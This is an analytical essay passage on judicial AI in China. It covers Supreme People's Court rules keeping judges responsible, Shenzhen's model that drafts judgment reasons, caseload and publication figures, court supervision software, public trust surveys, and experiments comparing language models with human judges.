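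A weakness of this division is that someone has to notice when a case is difficult. On paper, Liao Dan's case was a fraud of a known amount, committed with a forged stamp. A sorting program might well have classified it as simple, and the reason for mercy would have come up only if somebody had asked why he did it.

The SPC makes no exception for simple cases. Its ban on replacing judges, which Jia cites, comes from an opinion of 8 December 2022, *关于规范和加强人工智能司法应用的意见* (Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Judicial Application of AI). Under it, software may only provide a reference for judging or for supervising judges, and the judge bears the responsibility. This extends China's judicial responsibility system, under which whoever decides a case answers for the decision, to the use of AI. The SPC thus grounds the limit in authority, which Ma does not quite manage to do. In the 2026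 work report, the SPC repeats that AI is "auxiliary" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

On fairness, the SPC requires products to be free of discrimination and bias, and wants ethics committees to help control the risks. Developers must make a system's data, reasoning and workings open to explanation, testing and verification. But they owe this to the "relevant responsible bodies" that review the system, and the opinion contains no procedure for a party to challenge a recommendation in their own case. *Same Words, Different Worlds* (Lim and Akdemir, 2026) finds that this is part of a wider pattern. Transparency in Chinese courts mainly lets supervisors see what is going on, while in American, British and Australian courts it lets the parties contest what a system does, and the redress Ma hopes for depends on their being able to do so.

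The SPC also gives every user the right to refuse AI assistance and to stop using it at any time. But it promotes deviation alerts as a court management tool and does not say whether a judge may turn them off. A judge who ignores the software's suggestion may still have to explain the result to a superior.

Private companies complicate responsibility further. Zheng Xi (2025), in *科技企业参与人工智能司法应用及其规制* (Technology Companies' Participation in Judicial AI and Its Regulation), argues that they have taken on three roles beyond technical support. They process court data, and one company has equipped more than 5,000 courtrooms and handles over 20,000 hours of recorded hearings a day. They influence procedure through software that assigns cases and tracks deadlines. They also take part in judging, because their products suggest similar cases and assess evidence. The law lets judges disagree with these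 products, but Zheng thinks the products' scientific appearance makes this hard, and that people tend to drift towards a suggested answer once they have seen it.

If so, the judge answers for a decision that a company helped to make, and each can blame the other. Zheng, like Ji before him, fears that this would leave the responsibility system without a real basis. Zheng does not measure how often judges defer to the software, but the argument shows why naming a responsible person is not enough. Judges can fairly be held responsible for a decision only if they have time to examine the software's advice and can reject it without being punished.

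Senior court officials, as well as software and its makers, can influence a judge's decision. In 2025, according to the work report, court presidents and division heads reviewed 14.163 million cases, equal to 39 per cent of the cases Chinese courts concluded that year. The SPC reports this in the same paragraph as its commitment that those who hear a case should decide it and answer for it. Such review may catch errors, but it can also mean that someone other than the judge who signs the judgment helped shape it.

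Zheng proposes more concrete safeguards than Ma. Companies should have no part in convicting defendants or creating legal rules. Judges should take technical problems to the court's own technical department, not directly to the supplier. Where software seriously affects a person's rights, the company should disclose how it works, if necessary under a confidentiality agreement. *Judicial Artificial Intelligence* (Liu, 2022), a study of the 206 System, adds that the software strengthens the police, prosecutors and courts against the defendant, and suggests using AI to strengthen the parties as well. A defence lawyer with a comparable tool could look for similar cases that the court's system had left out.

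## What field studies, court figures, surveys and experiments have found

Zheng Xi and Ji both fear that judges will drift towards answers that software suggests. In Shenzhen's courts, the judge answers first and a large language model then writes the reasons. The system went into use on 28 June 2024. From July to November that year, Liu Zhuang, a legal scholar at the University of Hong Kong, interviewed about twenty local judges and developers, according to Yicai's *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026) (AI Takes Part in More Than 600,000 Shenzhen Cases: How to Protect Judicial Fairness?).

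### The judge decides and the model explains

Shenzhen's intermediate court began the project in 2023 with a Chinese AI company and assigned eleven judges to it full time to make sure the model did what judges needed. In *How do judges use large language models?*, Liu and Li (2025) report that the judge reaches an initial decision, the model generates reasoning based on it, and the judge revises that text into the final judgment. They expect this pattern to last however good the technology becomes, because judges will still be responsible for the outcome.

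The arrangement meets Ma's condition that a human should decide. But Ma also hoped that models would correct one judge's limited experience with that of many, and the arrangement gives up much of that benefit because the model writes arguments for whatever the judge has decided.

Having a model write the explanation after the judge has decided may make her mistakes harder to correct. People who write out their reasons sometimes find that the reasons don't support their conclusion. Suppose a judge has decided that a clause in a loan contract is void. If she writes the explanation herself, she may discover that the provision she relied on covers only consumer loans, and change her mind. A model starts from her conclusion and selects material that supports it, so she gets a well-organised argument and may never notice the mistake. Liu calls this an "echo of bias" and thinks it gets worse as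 models get better at writing.

Liu and Li based this worry on behavioural research. Their own experiment with real judges produced mixed evidence, and in June 2026 Liu still described the echo as a concern that nobody had adequately confirmed. The concern is a good reason to test the system further, but it is not evidence of what has happened in Shenzhen.

The software can also influence a judge before the initial decision. It summarises the facts from the parties' papers, identifies the disputed issues and suggests questions for the hearing. Since 2026 judges have been able to question an AI agent that searches the case file. A judge who starts from the model's list of issues may overlook one that the model missed. Choosing which facts and issues belong in a summary comes close to making a substantive judgment, although Liu says the system makes none.

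Many judges resisted the system at first because it meant learning a new way of working, but most who tried it changed their minds. A senior judge who hears complicated company cases told Liu that even someone who writes everything down can miss a detail, whereas the AI doesn't forget. Judges who specialise in small loans saw little use for it because their cases need little complex reasoning. One judge found it unhelpful in both very simple and very complex cases, but others with long experience of company cases used it to draft reasoning in complex ones.

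These opinions don't fit the division of labour that Wang proposes and Ma hints at, in which AI handles simple cases and people handle difficult ones. AI drafting has the least to offer in the simplest cases, and some judges want help where the reasoning is hard. A persuasive argument for the wrong answer would also be hardest to spot in those cases.

Liu nevertheless thinks the system carries little risk and brings large benefits. He points out that many judges in China and abroad already use commercial chatbots privately, that these may invent things or leak confidential information, and that courts can control their own system better. Shenzhen's model looks up the law in a database before it writes. Chinese judgments also don't cite earlier cases in their reasoning, so the model has fewer chances to invent an authority. These are strong reasons to prefer a court's own system to a commercial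 chatbot, but they don't remove the worry about echoes, because a model can cite a real statute in support of a wrong decision.

### What the caseload figures measure

By mid-2026 the system had assisted with more than 600,000 cases. The SPC had added it to the national case platform and planned to introduce it nationwide after a pilot in 23 courts. Three months earlier, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026), the SPC's president, Zhang Jun, had warned the national legislature that relying on algorithms could compromise judicial fairness. Liu expects the rollout to be costly. Some courts in central and western China have lighter caseloads and fewer digital files, and he doubts that all of them need the system enough to justify the computing power.

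The main official evidence for the system is speed. In *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*, William Zheng reports the Shenzhen court's own figures, which show that its judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025. That was 249 (50 per cent) more than in 2024 and 261 more than the average in Guangdong province.

These figures don't isolate the effect of AI, because the number of cases per judge also depends on how many people sue and how many judges the court employs. If new cases rose by a fifth and the number of judges fell by a fifth, each judge would have 50 per cent more cases (1.2 ÷ 0.8 = 1.5), with or without a language model. If the judges kept up by working longer or settling more disputes, the court would report the same increase. The court also used the model for half of 2024, so the figures don't compare a full year without it with a full year with it.

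Shenzhen's judges were busier than the provincial average in 2025, but they may have been busier before. A better test would compare the change in Shenzhen with the change over the same period in similar cities without such a system. It would also separate the effect of the model's drafting from that of the rest of the software, which covers 85 procedures from filing to the preparation of documents. Judges with small-loan cases had little interest in the model, so if such cases contributed much to the increase, drafting is unlikely to explain it.

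The figures also do not measure quality. The average would rise whether a judge accepted every draft unread or used the time saved to study the evidence. To tell the difference, a court would have to check samples of judgments, or at least report reversals and retrials for the same kinds of case before and after the launch.

In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) created comparison groups by randomly assigning 1,559 Pakistani judges in 118 courts to receive an AI assistant with targeted training, the same assistant with general training, or general training alone. They estimate that giving a typical share of a district's judges the assistant with targeted training increased the cases resolved there by 6.3 per cent, while appeals fell slightly.

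### Who can see into the courts

Ma expected technology to open the courts to the public, but research has found that it also helps court leaders supervise cases. Papagianneas (2023), in *Automating Intervention in Chinese Justice*, argues that Chinese courts have two conflicting tasks. They should settle ordinary disputes by legal rules, but they must also protect social stability and carry out central policy, which sometimes requires court leaders to intervene. Software can flag sensitive cases for these leaders, while judges decide the rest by the rules.

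Papagianneas bases this on court documents and on official reports about "model" projects in Jiangxi and Yibin, which the judiciary selected for other courts to learn from. These reports are good evidence of what court leaders want from the software. Papagianneas did not examine how judges and their superiors use it, so the study can't establish how often an alert leads to intervention or whether judges have found ways around it.

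Other official sources describe the equipment in more detail. Fan cites a Shanghai warning system with 23 alert points for explicit comparisons alone, and one in Taizhou, in Zhejiang province, with 60 risk indicators and warnings in red, yellow and blue. By the end of 2021, 3,256 courts had software that automatically suggested similar cases. But Benjamin Chen told Judicature International that judges had generally not been very positive about such tools. They said the software found cases that were somewhat similar, but not close enough to help. Their complaint is about software that predates the current language models, but it applies to the period when Ma hoped algorithms would make courts decide similar cases the same way.

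For the public, the most direct test of Ma's "visible justice" is whether people can read judgments. Yicai gives the number that courts put on the national website each year:

| Year | Judgments published online (millions) |
| --- | --- |
| 2020 | 19.2 |
| 2021 | 14.9 |
| 2022 | 10.4 |
| 2023 | 5.03 |
| 2024 | 9.69 |
| 2025 | 10.98 |

The number of published judgments fell by almost three quarters between 2020, when Ma's article appeared, and 2023. By 2025 it had recovered to 57 per cent of the 2020 level. The SPC's work report implies that courts concluded about 36 million cases in 2025, so they published roughly three judgments for every ten cases. This ratio only approximates the disclosure rate, because some cases end without a judgment and courts may publish some judgments late.

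In January 2024 the SPC also opened a national database of judgments that only court staff can search, on the courts' private network. Courts published 19.2 million judgments in 2020 and still had the technical ability to publish that many in 2023, so how much the public can see depends on what officials choose to release. The same technology can let court staff see more while the public sees less. This is close to the "re-centralisation" that Ma predicted.

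When courts publish judgments, it can make a real difference. Shitong Qiao, who interviewed Chen and his co-author Zhiyu Li for Judicature International, recalled that after the case of a woman in Xuzhou attracted public attention, people searched the published judgments for other cases of kidnapped women, found hundreds, and saw how light the sentences had been. A litigant who can follow only her own case on a phone could not have discovered this.

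### What the public knows and trusts

Chen and Li (2020), in *How Will Technology Change the Face of Chinese Justice?*, studied how people view the court technology meant to serve them. They surveyed about 1,000 internet users and interviewed more than 100 people seeking legal aid as they entered or left legal aid clinics. More than half of the internet users had heard that courts publish judgments online, and a good number had visited the website. This supports Ma's claim that technology can make courts more visible, at least to people who are online and while publication was near its peak.

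Chen and Li asked the legal aid seekers whom they would believe if a machine and a human expert disagreed about a case, and most chose the human. Some explained that they could have a two-way conversation with a lawyer, and that a lawyer could look at a dispute more comprehensively. The minority who preferred the machine thought it more impartial or worried about the cost of a lawyer.

This matters because many courts have terminals in their lobbies that estimate a person's chance of winning and list how much money and time a lawsuit would take and how it would damage relationships. Li suggests that such an estimate can make people more willing to settle, even if it is no more accurate than other advice, because they feel they have made an informed choice. Ma warned that algorithms can look more scientific than they are. The court would benefit from that appearance if a terminal steered people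 away from a trial, and a poor prediction could lead someone to give up a strong case. Chen and Li did not measure how often this happens.

They also see a risk for lawyers. An app that helps one person file a complaint makes the courts more accessible, but it may keep that person from meeting a lawyer who has several clients with the same grievance and could press for a change in the law. Qiao was not entirely persuaded, and Chen agreed that this wasn't happening on a massive scale.

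In a newer survey, fewer than a fifth of Chinese internet users were willing to trust large language models in justice, according to Yicai. A centre for digital economy and law at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing ran the survey in 2025 with other institutions. The result is little evidence of what people think of Shenzhen's system in particular. Liu thinks some people imagine an AI judge that takes in a case and gives a verdict, and people who reject that might accept a drafting tool. But the distrust is a problem for the courts even if it rests on a misunderstanding, since the public can't easily check what the tool does. Liu's remedy is to publish every judgment.

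### Experiments with judges and models

Ma's claim that AI can promote formal justice but hardly achieve substantive justice is difficult to test in a working court, where nobody can give the same case to a judge and a machine under controlled conditions. American researchers have made this comparison with invented appeals. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges a war-crimes appeal based on a real case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Each judge saw one of four versions, which differed in whether the file made the defendant sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's decision.

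Precedent had no detectable effect on the judges, but the rates at which they upheld the decision differed by 45 per cent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that precedent would matter more than the defendant. *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024) later compared the 31 judges with 91 students from elite American law schools. The students did the opposite of the judges and followed precedent.

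In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave the same appeal to OpenAI's GPT-4o. As with the students, precedent strongly affected its decisions, but sympathy did not. They then tried to make it act more like a judge, for instance by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule or by telling it to consider sympathy. As they explain in *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), the model sometimes acknowledged the sympathetic facts but always dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

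The model applied the rule in the same way to both defendants, whatever their personal characteristics, which is formal justice. This fits Ma's view but does not test it, because Spamann and Klöhn deliberately chose characteristics that were legally irrelevant. A judge who favours a defendant because of them may be showing wisdom, as Posner and Saran suggest, or simply bias. Liao Dan's case was different, because his wife's illness explained why he committed the fraud and a court could properly take it into account. To test Ma's claim, an experiment would have to vary a fact that ought to matter but that no rule mentions, and check whether the model's decision changes.

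The study also had only about 15 judges for each defendant, so the margin of error on the difference between the defendants is roughly 35 percentage points either way. Sympathy probably affected the judges, but the size of the effect is very uncertain, and the study could have missed a moderate effect of precedent.

A larger experiment did not find the same thing. In *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide a car accident case. They found no evidence that sympathy influenced the judges, and at best weak evidence that the law did. Researchers later repeated this experiment with the newer GPT-5. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, from the University of Chicago Law School, describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner said that AI models given a problem about which jurisdiction's law applies had followed the rules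 consistently and without mistakes. The human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

Posner sees a possible weakness in the models' consistency, since law students are rigid in the same way and few people would want students as judges. This argument is more persuasive for the war-crimes appeal than for the car accident. The judges in the car-accident experiment showed no sign of departing from the law out of sympathy, which one could call judgment. Some of them made errors, so the model looks better there by almost any standard. That result supports the optimistic half of Ma's claim more clearly than the pessimistic half.

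Following precedent in two test cases doesn't make a model impartial in general, though. *LLMS on TRIAL* compiled 177,100 case facts and varied 65 characteristics to test whether models' judgments changed when they shouldn't. It found widespread inconsistency and bias, and newer or larger models were not significantly fairer. These findings agree with Ma's argument against perfect objectivity, though nobody could run the same audit on a human judge.

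### Where the evidence agrees and where it clashes

The evidence is most consistent on speed. Most judges who tried Shenzhen's system told Liu that it made them more efficient, the court's figures rose, and the randomised Pakistani trial also found a gain. The size of the gain in China is still unknown, and Chen and Li are sceptical of official claims that the time a case takes has been halved.

The evidence on consistency seems to conflict, partly because the studies examine different uses of AI. In the American experiments the model decides the appeal, so the outcome changes because sympathy doesn't affect its decisions. In Shenzhen the judge decides first and the model then supplies legal reasons. If a defendant's story has swayed the judge, the model will support that decision rather than correct it, even if such stories have no effect on the model itself.

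Judges can do the same without software. In the war-crimes experiment, their written reasons discussed precedent and policy but did not mention the defendant's characteristics. Published reasons may leave out what influenced the judge, so publishing every judgment would make justice less visible than Ma hoped. The gap between the published reasons and the actual ones can widen when a model writes the first draft, because the model may have only the case file and the result it has to justify.

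The interviews and the research on supervision also point to opposite effects of software on judges. Liu and Li describe a model whose output reinforces the judge's first view, while Papagianneas and Fan describe systems that report the judge's departures from the norm. In the same court, a judge with an unusual case could receive both a persuasive draft supporting her decision and an alert that it departs from the norm. She might keep the decision because of the draft or abandon it to avoid questions from a superior, in either case without having to reconsider whether it was right.
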